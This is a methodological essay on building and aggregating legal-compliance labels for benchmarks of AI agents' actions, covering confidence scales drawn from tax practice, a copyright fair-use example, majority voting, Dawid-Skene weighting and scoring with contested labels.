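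*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a definition under which an agent intends an effect if it would regard its action as a failure without that effect. Suppose an agent tells a buyer that a damaged car has never been in an accident. If the buyer walks away, the agent has failed, so it intended the sale. But if the buyer knows about the accident and buys the car anyway, the agent has still succeeded, which suggests that it didn't intend the deception. Most lawyers would say it did, since it chose deception as its means. A designer who uses this definition should add that an agent also intends the means it chooses.

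*Operational Agency* (2026) infers intent from the goals that engineers built a system to pursue, and uses that intent to trace fault to developers and deployers. This helps decide who should pay, but a legality label concerns whether the action was unlawful.

### Elements and missing facts

Two labellers can both label an action lawful for incompatible reasons. Suppose the law forbids knowingly or recklessly making a false or misleading written statement to obtain property. One lawyer answers "lawful" because she thinks the statement was true, and another because he thinks it was false but the agent didn't know and wasn't reckless. Asking them about each element separately would show that they disagree.

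It would also show where disagreement accumulates. If two lawyers agree on each of four elements 95% of the time, and their disagreements are unrelated, they agree on all four only about 81% of the time. Their final labels will match more often than that, because an action is lawful if any element is missing.

Participants at the Cambridge workshop discussed a more formal version of this approach, in which researchers draw a legal argument as a graph of steps leading to a conclusion. O'Keefe and colleagues report that others have done this for American trade secret law and the right to a fair trial. A labelling form can be much simpler, with one line for each element. Some legal tests, including fair use, require judges to weigh several factors, so labellers should record on the form which side each factor favours and how much it matters.

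Labellers should also say what added fact would change their answer. If three of five lawyers say the scraping item depends on whether the user ticked "I agree", the designer has left out a fact and should write two items, one for each case. If they say only a new ruling from the appeal court would change their minds, the facts are probably complete and the disagreement is about law. Finding this out takes the least work during a trial run with a few lawyers.

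### Asking for a view, a forecast and reasons

The form can first ask for the labeller's own answer and then ask, "If 100 judges of this court each decided the question alone, how many would find the action unlawful?" This separates her reading of the law from her prediction of what judges would do.

The lawyer's own label and her forecast of the judges' answers are both useful. If two lawyers choose opposite labels but each expects the judges to divide about equally, they agree that the case is contested. If a lawyer answers "unlawful" and expects 95 judges to agree, but half the panel answers "lawful", either she has misjudged opinion in her profession or the panel has missed something she knows. A rating of how hard the case felt can't replace the forecast, because people in a small minority also tend to find a case hard.

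Lawyers' forecasts can be poor, as the Supreme Court predictions showed, so a designer shouldn't treat the expected number as a measurement of judges' opinions. Asking for it separately mainly keeps it from influencing the labeller's own answer. The number can also help in combining the opinions later.

Each labeller should also name the authorities she relied on and the step in the argument that decided her answer. These reasons help to distinguish an oversight from a real difference of interpretation. If one lawyer has missed a binding decision, another can point it out, but if both have read it and disagree about how far it extends, more checking won't resolve the disagreement.

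### How tax advisers grade their certainty

American tax advisers have long needed words for degrees of legal confidence, because penalties depend on them. A taxpayer who substantially understates income tax may owe an extra 20% of the underpayment, but generally not on a position for which there was "substantial authority". The regulation requires the supporting authorities to have substantial weight relative to the opposing ones. This standard is lower than "more likely than not", which means a chance of more than 50% that the position would be upheld, but higher than "reasonable basis".

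Two contradictory positions can both have substantial authority, so a position can receive this grade without anyone deciding which side is right. The taxpayer's own belief is irrelevant. The regulation lists the sources that count as authority, which include statutes, court cases and official rulings but not treatises or lawyers' opinions. The position must have had substantial authority either when the taxpayer filed the return or on the last day of the tax year. A designer could give labellers similar rules about which sources count and which date to use.

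Hall and Cummings (2022), in *Tax Opinion Procedures and Policies*, list five confidence levels for written opinions: reasonable basis, substantial authority, more likely than not, "should" and "will". According to Smith's *Tax opinion confidence levels*, "should" has no direct source in the tax code or regulations. Substantial authority has no official percentage, according to The Tax Adviser's *Tax return positions*. The percentages practitioners use come largely from custom. The staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation collected them in the *Study of Present-Law Penalty and Interest Provisions* (1999).

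| Grade | Chance that the position succeeds | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Will, should | No official figure | – |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Regulation |
| Substantial authority | 40% | Survey of the literature |
| Realistic possibility | One in three or better | Regulation in force in 1999 |
| Reasonable basis | 20% | Survey of the literature |
| Not frivolous | 5–10% | Survey of the literature |

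The committee's staff warned that the figures are not very precise and show only how strict the standards are relative to one another. The penalty rules for tax preparers have changed since 1999, but accountants' professional standards still use "realistic possibility".

### When reasonable lawyers could not disagree

Three other legal doctrines have no percentage attached and depend less on the strength of one side's argument than on whether a reasonable person could answer the question differently.

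American officials who violate someone's rights usually don't have to pay damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011), a right is clearly established if every reasonable official would have understood that the conduct was unlawful. Existing precedent must have put the question "beyond debate", though an earlier case with identical facts isn't required.

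*Zorn v. Linton* (2026) shows why a designer can't translate this test directly into a label. A Vermont police sergeant used a painful wristlock to lift a protester who refused to stand. According to Dorsey's *March 23 Supreme Court Update*, the trial judge thought the law had not been clearly established, but the appeal court thought a 2004 decision had settled it. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, with three justices dissenting. Ryan's *From the United States Supreme Court* (2026) explains that the Court didn't decide whether the sergeant's use of force was reasonable, so a designer who recorded his conduct as "lawful" would have misread the ruling. Labellers may also disagree, as the judges did, about whether the law was clear.

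In federal habeas corpus cases, judges have to distinguish their own view of the law from the range of reasonable views. A prisoner convicted in a state court may ask a federal court to set the conviction aside. Under a 1996 statute, if the state court has already rejected his legal argument, he generally has to show that its decision was contrary to clearly established Supreme Court law or applied that law unreasonably. In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the Supreme Court held that he must lose if "fairminded jurists could disagree" about whether the state court was right. A federal judge may therefore have to leave a state court's decision in place even if she believes it was wrong.

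European Union law has a comparable rule for national courts whose decisions nobody can appeal. They must normally refer unsettled questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. In *CILFIT* (1982), that court made an exception for questions whose answer is so obvious that it leaves no reasonable doubt. But the national judges must also be convinced that the answer would be equally obvious to the Court of Justice and to courts in other member states.

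In *Consorzio Italian Management* (2021), the Court of Justice added that another possible reading doesn't by itself create reasonable doubt, though judges must take particular care if courts have reached conflicting decisions. A court that relies on the exception must also give reasons. It therefore has to provide its own reading, its view of what other judges would think, and its reasons, and a labelling form should ask for all three.

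### A five-step scale

The tax grades suggest where to put the boundaries of a scale for the labeller's own reading of the law. Each grade measures the strength of one side's position, so a scale for legality has to apply the grades to both the position that the action is lawful and the position that it is unlawful. The percentages below are the labeller's estimate of the chance that "unlawful" is the correct answer.

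| Answer | Chance that it is unlawful | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly lawful | Under 5% | A claim that it was unlawful would be frivolous |
| Probably lawful | 5–40% | The case for "unlawful" is real but weaker |
| Arguable either way | 40–60% | Both sides have substantial authority |
| Probably unlawful | Over 60%, up to 95% | The case for "lawful" is real but weaker |
| Clearly unlawful | Over 95% | A defence of it would be frivolous |
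| Facts insufficient | No number | The labeller names the missing fact |

The 5% and 40% boundaries come from the committee's survey. No rule applies them outside tax, and a designer may choose others as long as she states them on the form and in her results.

"Facts insufficient" is separate from the middle step because a designer can fix an item that lacks a fact by adding it, while an item that is arguable on complete facts may already be well written. Without the separate option, labellers who need more information will probably choose the middle step and make the law look more unsettled than it is.

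The instructions should also tell labellers not to break ties with the burden of proof. Breaking ties that way would produce "lawful" for Capps's yellow house but "unlawful" in a copyright case, where the person who relies on fair use has to establish it. Labellers who choose "arguable either way" should say in their reasons whether they think the law leaves the question open or has an answer they can't determine.

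One obvious objection to such a scale is that people read the same words differently, as they do in tax practice. Wood LLP's *The Uneasy Topic of Tax Opinion* gives "reasonable basis" as roughly a one-in-three chance of success, while the same law firm's *Should You Get a Tax Opinion Before* gives 20% or 25%. Official meanings also change. Under an older rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, a position had a reasonable basis if it was arguable but fairly unlikely to win in court, whereas the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) excludes a position that is "merely arguable".

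Printing numbers next to the words removes much of this problem. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues tested this with sentences from climate reports that used phrases such as "very likely". Readers often interpreted the phrases differently from the reports' guidelines, but came closer to the guidelines when the sentences included the numerical ranges.

Putting numbers on the scale doesn't make a lawyer's judgement more precise. Federal Tax Procedure (2019), a blog on tax litigation, notes that the difference between a 49% and a 51% opinion is probably impossible to measure with confidence, even though a "more likely than not" opinion depends on that difference. The scale avoids a boundary at 50%, but a lawyer whose estimate is close to 40% or 60% could still reasonably choose either of two steps. A designer should treat answers one step apart as a small difference. Before the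 real labelling starts, she can have labellers practise on a few items and discuss any they placed two or more steps apart.

### A photograph in a slide deck

Copyright-Bench leaves out fair use, so a photograph whose legal status depends on it makes a useful example of a contested item. The facts common to all versions might read as follows:

> On 2 June 2025, an AI agent working for a consulting firm in New York builds a slide deck that the firm will present to 30 paying clients and then email to them. The agent copies a photograph of a hiker from a photographer's website into one slide. The photographer owns a valid US copyright in the picture and sells licences for business presentations. The agent has read her copyright notice. Assume that these facts are proved and that she sues. Would a human employee who did the same have infringed her copyright under federal law as it applied in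 New York on that date?

The item covers only civil infringement, which doesn't require intent or knowledge, so the agent's reading of the notice could affect the damages but not the label. The facts establish ownership and copying. Section 106 of the Copyright Act gives the owner the exclusive right to reproduce the work, so the label depends on whether she gave permission and, if not, whether section 107 excuses the copying as fair use.

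Section 107 lists criticism and comment among the possible purposes of fair use. It requires courts to consider the purpose of the use (including whether it is commercial), the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on its market. Three sets of added facts change where the item falls on the scale.

| Added facts | Expected answer | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has bought a licence that covers this presentation | Clearly lawful | Section 106 |
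| There is no licence. The deck is about outdoor advertising. The whole photograph appears beside three sentences, one about how its framing hides other hikers and two about advertising in general | Arguable either way | Section 107; *Campbell* and *Bill Graham* against *Warhol* and *Texaco* |
| There is no licence. The deck is about tax planning, and the photograph fills the title slide as decoration | Clearly unlawful | Sections 106 and 107; *Warhol*; *Brammer* |

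The licensed version is clearly lawful because section 106 lets the owner authorise copying. A version using one of the public-domain images from Hui and colleagues would also be clearly lawful, because section 105 excludes federal government works from copyright. Neither version tests an agent's understanding of fair use, because neither raises a fair use question.

In the contested version, a lawyer defending the firm would begin with *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), in which the Supreme Court held that a commercial parody of a song could be fair use. She would add *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), in which the federal appeal court in New York allowed a publisher to reproduce small versions of concert posters in an illustrated history of the Grateful Dead. It is hard to discuss how a photograph hides other hikers without showing the photograph.

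The photographer's lawyer would cite *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023) in reply. The foundation had licensed Warhol's portrait of Prince, based on Lynn Goldsmith's photograph, to a magazine. The Supreme Court held that the purpose of this use weighed against the foundation because the use was commercial and served substantially the same purpose as the photograph. The lawyer would also cite *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), in which the New York appeal court gave weight to the market for licences when it ruled against a company whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. Here the agent used the whole picture, the photographer sells licences for business presentations, and two of the three sentences could accompany any picture of a hiker.

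In the decorative version, there is no commentary to justify the copying, and the agent uses the picture for the purpose for which the photographer sells licences. *Brammer v. Violent Hues* (2019) supports the same answer, because the federal appeal court in Virginia rejected a fair-use defence for a photograph that a film festival's website had used to illustrate a guide to the area. That decision doesn't bind courts in New York but is consistent with those that do. The small audience is no defence either, because the agent infringed the reproduction right when it copied the picture into the deck. Hui and colleagues included investor presentations in their benchmark partly to test whether agents are less careful when few people will see the result.

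Suppose two lawyers label the contested version. One chooses "probably lawful", puts the chance of infringement at 30% and expects 45 of 100 judges to find it unlawful. The other chooses "probably unlawful", puts the chance at 70% and expects 55 judges to find it unlawful. If the form offered only "lawful" and "unlawful", their answers would contradict each other, but their forecasts show that both expect judges to be closely divided.

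Both lawyers are asked what would change their answers. The first says she would switch if none of the three sentences discussed this particular photograph, and the second says he would switch if all three did. They agree about which fact matters but disagree about how much commentary on the picture the law requires. The designer can find out how many such sentences it takes to change lawyers' answers by writing versions with none, one, two and three.

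## Combining several opinions into one label

The two lawyers gave the photograph in the slide deck opposite labels, but most scoring programs accept only one label per item. The designer could count votes, give some lawyers more weight than others, ask the panel to discuss the item, or let a senior lawyer decide. She could also keep the split as the label. Each method depends on an assumption about why the lawyers disagree.

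### Counting votes

The usual argument for majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. According to *Bridging Dependence* (2026), the theorem assumes that every voter picks one of two options, and that all voters are equally likely to be right and more likely to be right than wrong. It also assumes that voters don't influence one another and that no outside factor influences them all. Under these conditions, the chance that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

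If five lawyers are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right whenever three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ = 0.205 + 0.410 + 0.328 = 94%

The 94% is an average over close votes and unanimous ones. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the chance that the majority is right once the votes are in:

1 / (1 + (q/p)ᵈ)

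Here p is the chance that each voter is right, q is 1 − p, and d is the margin. For the five lawyers, a unanimous vote is right 99.9% of the time, a four-to-one vote 98.5% and a three-to-two vote 80%. A three-to-two majority is no more reliable than one lawyer, because the two dissenting votes cancel out two of the majority's three.

The formula also leaves out which side won. If 80% of the items in a test are unlawful, a three-to-two vote for "unlawful" is right 94% of the time, but a three-to-two vote for "lawful" is right only half the time.

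The designer could require a bigger majority. Kornhauser and Sager (1986) point out in *Unpacking the Court* that such a rule needs a default for cases in which neither side reaches the threshold. If she requires four votes out of five and records everything else as contested, then with the same lawyers about 26% of items would be contested, and 99% of the labels on the rest would be right.

### When labellers make the same mistakes

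These figures all assume that the lawyers' mistakes are unrelated. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that this assumption is false in courtrooms and on many expert panels, because everyone judges from the same evidence. Labellers also work from the same evidence, so a misleading sentence in an item can mislead all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also lists shared concepts and methods as common influences. For lawyers, those would include a shared law school, textbook or political outlook.

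The table shows how much this can matter. In every row, each of the five lawyers is right 80% of the time overall.

| How the lawyers' mistakes are related | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| Unrelated | 94% |
| Four lawyers each copy a senior colleague on half of the items | 83% |
| All are right 95% of the time on two-thirds of the items and 50% on the rest | 83% |
| Three always answer alike | 80% |

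In the third row, the items differ in difficulty, as they do in any test that mixes clear and contested cases, and no lawyer copies another. The encyclopedia describes a version of the theorem in which accuracy rises with the size of the group but levels off below 100%. Hiring more lawyers would barely help in this example, because five are already within 0.1 percentage points of that limit.

Adding lawyers to a panel makes its majority label less accurate on items that most lawyers get wrong. If each lawyer independently has a 40% chance of being right, the majority is right 32% of the time on a panel of five and about 2% of the time on a panel of 101. For example, if the doctrine that courts should defer to government agencies' interpretations of ambiguous laws was always mistaken, most American lawyers were wrong about it until the Supreme Court overruled it in 2024.

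For language models, there is a measurement of the loss. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation was 0.391, so nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

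By the same measure, ten people were worth about four to six votes. But Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers from a pool of 100 people. All answers were then scored against the majority of that pool, which probably makes the people look better than they should. The task also involved no law, so neither figure applies directly to lawyers.

### Weighting labellers by their estimated accuracy

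In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each labeller is when nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a provisional label for every item, such as the majority's. It treats these labels as true and works out how often each labeller matched them. It then uses those accuracies to recalculate the labels, giving more weight to the more accurate labellers, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

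Suppose lawyers A, B, C, D and E have labelled 100 items.

| How they divided | Items |
|---|---|
| Unanimous | 70 |
| One lawyer against four (each lawyer is alone twice) | 10 |
| A, B and C against D and E | 17 |
| D, E and one of the others against the remaining two | 3 |

D and E were in the minority on 19 items, so the first step puts their accuracy at 81%. A, B and C were each in the minority on four, which gives them 96%. (The full method estimates separate accuracies for lawful and unlawful items. This example uses one for both and treats the two answers as equally likely beforehand.)

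The second step turns each lawyer's accuracy into odds. A lawyer who is right 96% of the time has odds of 24 to 1, and one who is right 81% of the time has odds of about 4.3 to 1. On one of the last three items, A and B disagree with C, D and E. A and B's answer has a weight of 24 × 24 = 576, and the others' answer has a weight of 24 × 4.26 × 4.26, or about 436. A and B's answer now has a 57% chance of being right, and the next rounds increase the gap.

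| Round | Accuracy of A, B and C | Accuracy of D and E | Chance that the outvoted pair is right on the last three items |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 96.0% | 81.0% | 57% |
| Second | 96.5% | 79.3% | 66% |
| Final | 96.7% | 79.0% | 67% |

If D and E are careless, the method has probably corrected three labels. But if the 17 items all depend on whether to read a statute by its words or by its purpose, and D and E read by purpose, they made no mistakes on those items. The method assumes that each item has one true answer and that labellers depart from it by mistake, so it treats a minority school of thought as incompetence. It then gives D and E's answers less weight on three other items that have nothing to do with the dispute. If the designer had hired three purpose readers and two word readers, the method would have treated the word readers as incompetent instead.

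The method also does not correct mistakes that labellers share, because it assumes that their errors are independent given the true answer. When Kohli applied it to the nine models, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.7% on one set of questions and rose from 88.7% to 89.5% on another.

It is still useful for finding inattentive labellers if the designer runs it only on clear items, where she can assume a single answer. Having D and E label some of the 17 items again would also help show whether they had been careless.

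### Voting on elements or on the verdict

If labellers vote on each legal element separately, the designer has to decide which votes to count. Suppose three lawyers consider whether an agent put its user in breach of contract by downloading a shop's front page.

| | Did a contract exist? | Did its terms forbid the download? | Was there a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
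| Second lawyer | No | Yes | No |
| Third lawyer | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three lawyers think there was a contract, and two think its terms forbade the download. Together these findings amount to a breach, yet two of the three lawyers think there was no breach. This can happen without any of them reasoning badly, because the majorities on the two elements are different pairs of lawyers. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) describes the same pattern among three judges in a contract case and calls it the doctrinal paradox.

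Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's theorem to compare how often voting on each element and voting on the verdict produce the right answer. Voting on elements is always better at reaching the right answer for the right reasons. If the reasons don't matter, it is usually, but not always, better. In a related paper, *Democracy and Argument*, they explain that voting on the verdict does better relative to voting on elements when the panel is small, its members are less accurate and few cases satisfy every element. A verdict of "no breach" can be right by accident, since a lawyer who is wrong about which element is missing still reaches it.

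The table applies their model to five lawyers who are each right about each of two elements 80% of the time.

| True state of the item | Element voting finds a violation | Verdict voting finds a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Both elements present | 89% | 75% |
| One element missing | 5.5% | 3.2% |

A lawyer who finds a violation has found both elements, so a majority for a violation is also a majority for each element. Verdict voting therefore never labels an action a violation unless element voting does too. It produces fewer false findings of violation but leaves more real violations unlabelled. In this example, verdict voting is more accurate only if items with one element missing outnumber real violations by more than about six to one.

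Despite those figures, verdict voting is the better rule for the label itself. A reader who sees "unlawful" will assume that most of the panel thought the action unlawful, but under element voting most of them may have thought it lawful. American appeals courts usually count votes on the result, so verdict voting suits a label that forecasts a ruling. The advantage of element voting also depends on lawyers' mistakes about one element being unrelated to their mistakes about the other, which is doubtful when the same view of contract law shapes both answers.

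The designer should also count the votes on each element and mark an item as contested if the result differs from that of the verdict votes. In the example, this would keep her from labelling as "lawful" the 14% of real violations that element voting finds and verdict voting misses.

Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, reject any fixed rule for courts. They propose that judges who meet the paradox hold a "metavote" on which method to use, after discussing matters such as how serious the consequences are and whether the issues are independent. A test designer, however, should choose her rule before she sees any votes, since choosing it afterwards would amount to choosing the label.

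### Discussion and arbitration

Lawyers who disagree can also discuss the case with each other. Kornhauser and Sager say that a judge who deliberates may learn of arguments she had not considered, be persuaded by a colleague's reasons, or feel pressure to move towards what the others will accept. The first two effects are likely to improve accuracy, while the third can suppress a correct but unusual view as easily as a foolish one. They think deliberation helps on balance, but say this is partly an empirical question they can't settle.

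A cautious way to use discussion is to have annotators discuss the guidelines together but label independently. For an Italian project described in *Annotators-in-the-loop* (2023), Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues had nine law professionals divide 50 judgments on unfair competition into sections, such as the parties' claims, the court's reasoning and its decision. The whole group met three times to renegotiate the guidelines, but two or three people then labelled each judgment independently. They were slightly more certain after the meetings, and all but one of those who answered a questionnaire said the meetings had helped them understand the task.

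The project had no comparison group or answer key, so it is unknown whether the labellers became more accurate. On average, they changed few of their earlier labels. They still disagreed about where reasoning ends and a decision begins, even after discussing the question at length. Zanoli and colleagues declined to merge the different readings into a single correct version.

In *Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism*, Koref, Held and colleagues (2025) had at least two trained labellers independently judge whether each of 272 decisions by the Czech Republic's two supreme courts was formalistic. This roughly means that the decision kept to the wording of rules and avoided arguments based on purpose or principle. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.65. When the labellers disagreed, they had to discuss the case, propose an answer and justify it. An arbiter, one of the paper's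 authors, reviewed the proposal and could overrule it. For finer labels on single paragraphs, the arbiter simply chose between the labellers' answers.

Having two lawyers label every item and a third, the arbiter, settle their disagreements takes less work than having all three label everything. Suppose each lawyer is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The final label is then right in 0.64 + 0.32 × 0.8 ≈ 90% of cases, the same as with a majority vote of three, but the arbiter reads only the 32% of items on which the first two disagree. If the arbiter is right 90% of the time, the final label is right in 93% of cases.

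That gain depends on the disagreements being mistakes. Koref and colleagues report that most disagreements over the paragraph labels were reasonable and that clear mistakes were rare. When a disagreement is reasonable, the arbiter supplies a third opinion, and calling it the correct label hides that two trained people had good reasons to differ. The Czech team preserved this information by publishing every labeller's original answers along with the final ones. Readers can then check whether the arbiter imposed his own view, as van Dijck and colleagues suspected their own arbiter had done.

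The designer loses similar evidence if the lawyers discuss an item and she keeps only their final vote. Suppose five lawyers split three to two, then talk and become unanimous. If the designer applied the margin formula to the final vote, her confidence would rise from 80% to 99.9%, even though the same five people have read the same item. The lawyers should therefore record their answers before they talk, and the designer should keep those answers as well as the final vote.

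### Keeping the split

The designer can use a soft label, which records how opinion divided rather than selecting one opinion. It describes what the profession thinks without assuming that the law has an answer.

A small panel gives only a rough idea of that opinion. If four of five lawyers call an action unlawful, the natural estimate is that 80% of all lawyers would. But a different five might have divided differently. A standard way to allow for this is to begin by treating every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior) and then update on the votes. With s "unlawful" answers from n lawyers, the best estimate of the share becomes

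(s + 1) / (n + 2)

If four out of five randomly chosen lawyers call an action unlawful, the estimated share of all lawyers who would agree is 5/7, or 71%. This estimate starts by treating every possible share as equally likely. There is a 95% chance that the true share lies between about 36% and 96%, so the action might be one that most lawyers would defend or that nearly all would condemn.

| "Unlawful" answers | Estimated share of all lawyers | 95% interval |
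|---|---|---|
| 4 of 5 | 71% | 36–96% |
| 5 of 5 | 86% | 54–99.6% |
| 8 of 10 | 75% | 48–94% |
| 16 of 20 | 77% | 58–92% |
| 40 of 50 | 79% | 67–89% |

Five lawyers can all agree on a label even when 40% of the profession would disagree with it. Adding lawyers improves precision slowly, since halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many. The Czech project spent more than 1,000 hours, including training and trial runs, on about 450 decisions, or roughly two hours each. Short written items take less time, but at 15 minutes per answer, 20 lawyers each labelling 500 items would still need 2,500 hours in total.

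Adding lawyers only where the first few disagree requires fewer answers. In the earlier example of a test with 80 clear items and 20 contested ones, two lawyers would disagree 2% of the time on a clear item and 45% of the time on a contested one. A first panel of five would split on about 17 of the contested items and four of the clear ones. Adding 15 lawyers for those 21 items brings the total to about 820 answers, compared with 2,000 if 20 lawyers labelled everything. About three contested items would get no extra lawyers because the first five happened to agree.

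When a test has many items, measuring disagreement precisely on each one may matter less than measuring the average. Five lawyers are too few to show whether a particular action divides the profession 60 to 40 or 90 to 10, but their answers to 500 items can show fairly well how much disagreement there is across the whole test.

### Who should be on the panel

The intervals in the table assume that the panel is a random sample of the lawyers whose opinions matter. Five volunteers from one firm are not a random sample, and 50 volunteers from the same firm would only give a narrower interval around a figure that might be wrong.

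Whose opinions to combine depends on what the label is meant to show. Kornhauser and Sager distinguish a group's accuracy from its "fit", meaning how well its decisions match those a larger group would have made. If people differ in ability, choosing the ablest is best for accuracy, and choosing at random is best for fit. The best specialists available should therefore decide the label if it is meant to give the legally correct answer. If it is meant to show professional agreement, the opinions should come from a random sample of lawyers who practise in the field, including less able ones.

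If the label is meant to forecast what a court would do, the most suitable labellers are judges or former judges of that court, chosen the way the court assigns cases. Specialists are a weaker substitute, given their record in predicting Supreme Court decisions. If the label depends only on the words of a document, careful readers without legal training may be enough.

Practising lawyers often work for one side. In employment law, most represent either workers or companies, and years of arguing one way probably affect how they read a doubtful statute, much as a classroom role biased Spamann's students. Suppose workers' lawyers would call a certain dismissal unlawful 80% of the time and companies' lawyers 40% of the time. If the two groups are equally large, the figure for the whole profession is 60%. A panel drawn from one side would miss that figure by 20 points on average, whatever its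 size, whereas a panel with three lawyers from each side would average 60%. The designer can add a former judge if the panel needs an odd number of members.

If the label forecasts a court's rulings, the panel's mix of people who follow a law's words and people who follow its purpose should also roughly match the court's. For other labels, no mix is obviously correct, and a majority vote would mostly reflect whom the designer hired. In the Dawid and Skene example, the designer could report the 17 disputed items as "unlawful if courts follow the words, lawful if they follow the purpose". She would need to ask labellers about their approach before they see any items, so that she can't assign them to schools of interpretation afterwards to explain their votes.

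A panel can include language models, but several of them should not outvote the lawyers, because models can make similar errors. Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this problem. In Kohli's test, the three pairs of models with the most similar errors were each made up of models from two different companies.

### Separating slips from legal disagreement

A labeller who gives a different answer from the others may have ticked the wrong box, misread the facts or disagreed about the law. The designer should correct the wrong ticks and misreadings but preserve the disagreements about law. She can do this in stages if the form asks for the legal elements, the facts relied on, the authorities and the reasons.

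In one version of the website item, the agent opened the shop's terms before downloading the page. Five lawyers label this version without consulting one another, and three answer "unlawful".

The designer first checks that the answer on each form matches the reasons given for it. One of the three wrote that no contract existed and cited no other law that the agent might have broken, so her answer contradicts her reasons. The designer returns the form and asks her to make the two consistent, without telling her how anyone else voted or which part to change. She had ticked the wrong box and changes her answer to "lawful".

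Next, the designer compares the facts that the lawyers relied on. Another of the three wrote that the user had accepted the terms when he opened an account, but the item mentions no account. Because other readers might make the same assumption, the designer adds the sentence "The user has no account with the shop" and asks all five lawyers to answer again. That lawyer switches to "lawful", and the others keep their answers.

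One lawyer still answers "unlawful". The designer circulates a list of every authority that anyone cited, without names or votes, and lets each lawyer revise their answer once and explain why. This lets a lawyer correct an oversight with less pressure to conform than in a meeting. Nobody changes their answer. The dissenter has read the decisions that protect customers who never saw the terms. She thinks those decisions don't apply, because the agent did see the terms and its knowledge should count as the user's. The other four think the agent's knowledge should not count as the user's, and no court has settled the point.

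An arbiter could only add a sixth opinion, so the designer leaves the disagreement in place. She records the four votes for "lawful" and one for "unlawful", the question they disagreed on, and the original vote of three to two for "unlawful". If she had used the original majority, she would have labelled the item "unlawful" because of a misplaced tick and an account that did not exist.

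## Scoring and reporting with uncertain labels

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a test, and five lawyers label each one. They unanimously call 140 of the actions lawful and 20 unlawful, and they split over the other 40. The agent's violation rate is 10% (20/200) if none of the contested actions was unlawful, and 30% (60/200) if all of them were. The true rate lies in that range as long as the lawyers were right whenever they were unanimous.

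To report a single figure, the designer has to decide how to count the contested actions. The lawyers divided on them as follows.

| "Unlawful" answers out of five | Contested actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 4 |

On average, 45% of the panel answered "unlawful" for the 40 contested actions. If each contested action counts as a fraction of a violation equal to the share of the panel that called it unlawful, the 40 actions add up to 18 violations. Adding the 20 uncontested violations gives a rate of 38/200, or 19%. If the majority decides, 16 of the contested actions count as violations, and the rate is 36/200, or 18%.

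A researcher who reported the majority figure would normally add a 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200) = 5.3 percentage points

The margin in "18%, plus or minus 5 points" covers only sampling error from drawing these 200 items and not others. With 2,000 similar items it would shrink to under 2 points, but the contested actions would still leave a range from 10% to 30%. Allowing for sampling error with 200 items at both ends widens the range to roughly 6–36%.

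The best figure to report depends on what the labels are meant to represent. If they represent professional opinion, it is 19%, which estimates how often a randomly chosen lawyer would call a randomly chosen action unlawful. If they represent the legally correct answer, the range is better, because a 45% share of the panel doesn't mean that 45% of the contested actions broke the law. For example, 30 of the 40 contested actions might depend on a single question, such as whether terms that only the agent has read bind its user. All 30 would then be unlawful or none would, so the true rate would be either 10–15% or 25–30%, not 19%.

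Legal benchmarks seldom account for uncertain labels. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual measures for tasks that end in a decision: accuracy, precision, recall and F1 (a combination of precision and recall). Researchers normally calculate all four against a single reference answer.

### When two agents change places

On the same test, a second agent commits 28 clear violations but takes only 12 contested actions, whose average panel share is also 0.45.

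| How contested actions count | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| All lawful | 10% | 14% |
| By the panel's share | 19% | 16.7% |
| All unlawful | 30% | 20% |

If the same share w of each agent's contested actions is unlawful, the first agent looks better only when w is below about 29%, the solution to 20 + 40w = 28 + 12w. A designer can publish this break-even point and let readers judge whether the true share is more likely to be above or below it.

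A stricter test lets w differ between the agents but accounts for the contested actions they share. If both agents did the same thing on the same item, the action must get the same label for both, so the label can't affect the comparison. Suppose the agents share ten contested actions, only the first agent took another 30, and only the second took another two. The first agent's rate minus the second's then lies between −5 and +11 percentage points. (Ignoring the overlap would widen the range to −10 to +16.) If both ends of the range had the same sign, the ranking would hold on any view of the disputed law. The signs differ here, so the designer should report that the first agent commits fewer clear violations and takes more contested actions, and leave the agents unranked.

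In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) scored image classifiers on medical tasks both against yes-or-no labels and against the average opinion of the annotators. The best classifier changed on several tasks, and an old, simple network often moved to the top. Rankings based on average opinion were also more stable than those based on yes-or-no labels when the researchers repeatedly resampled the annotations.

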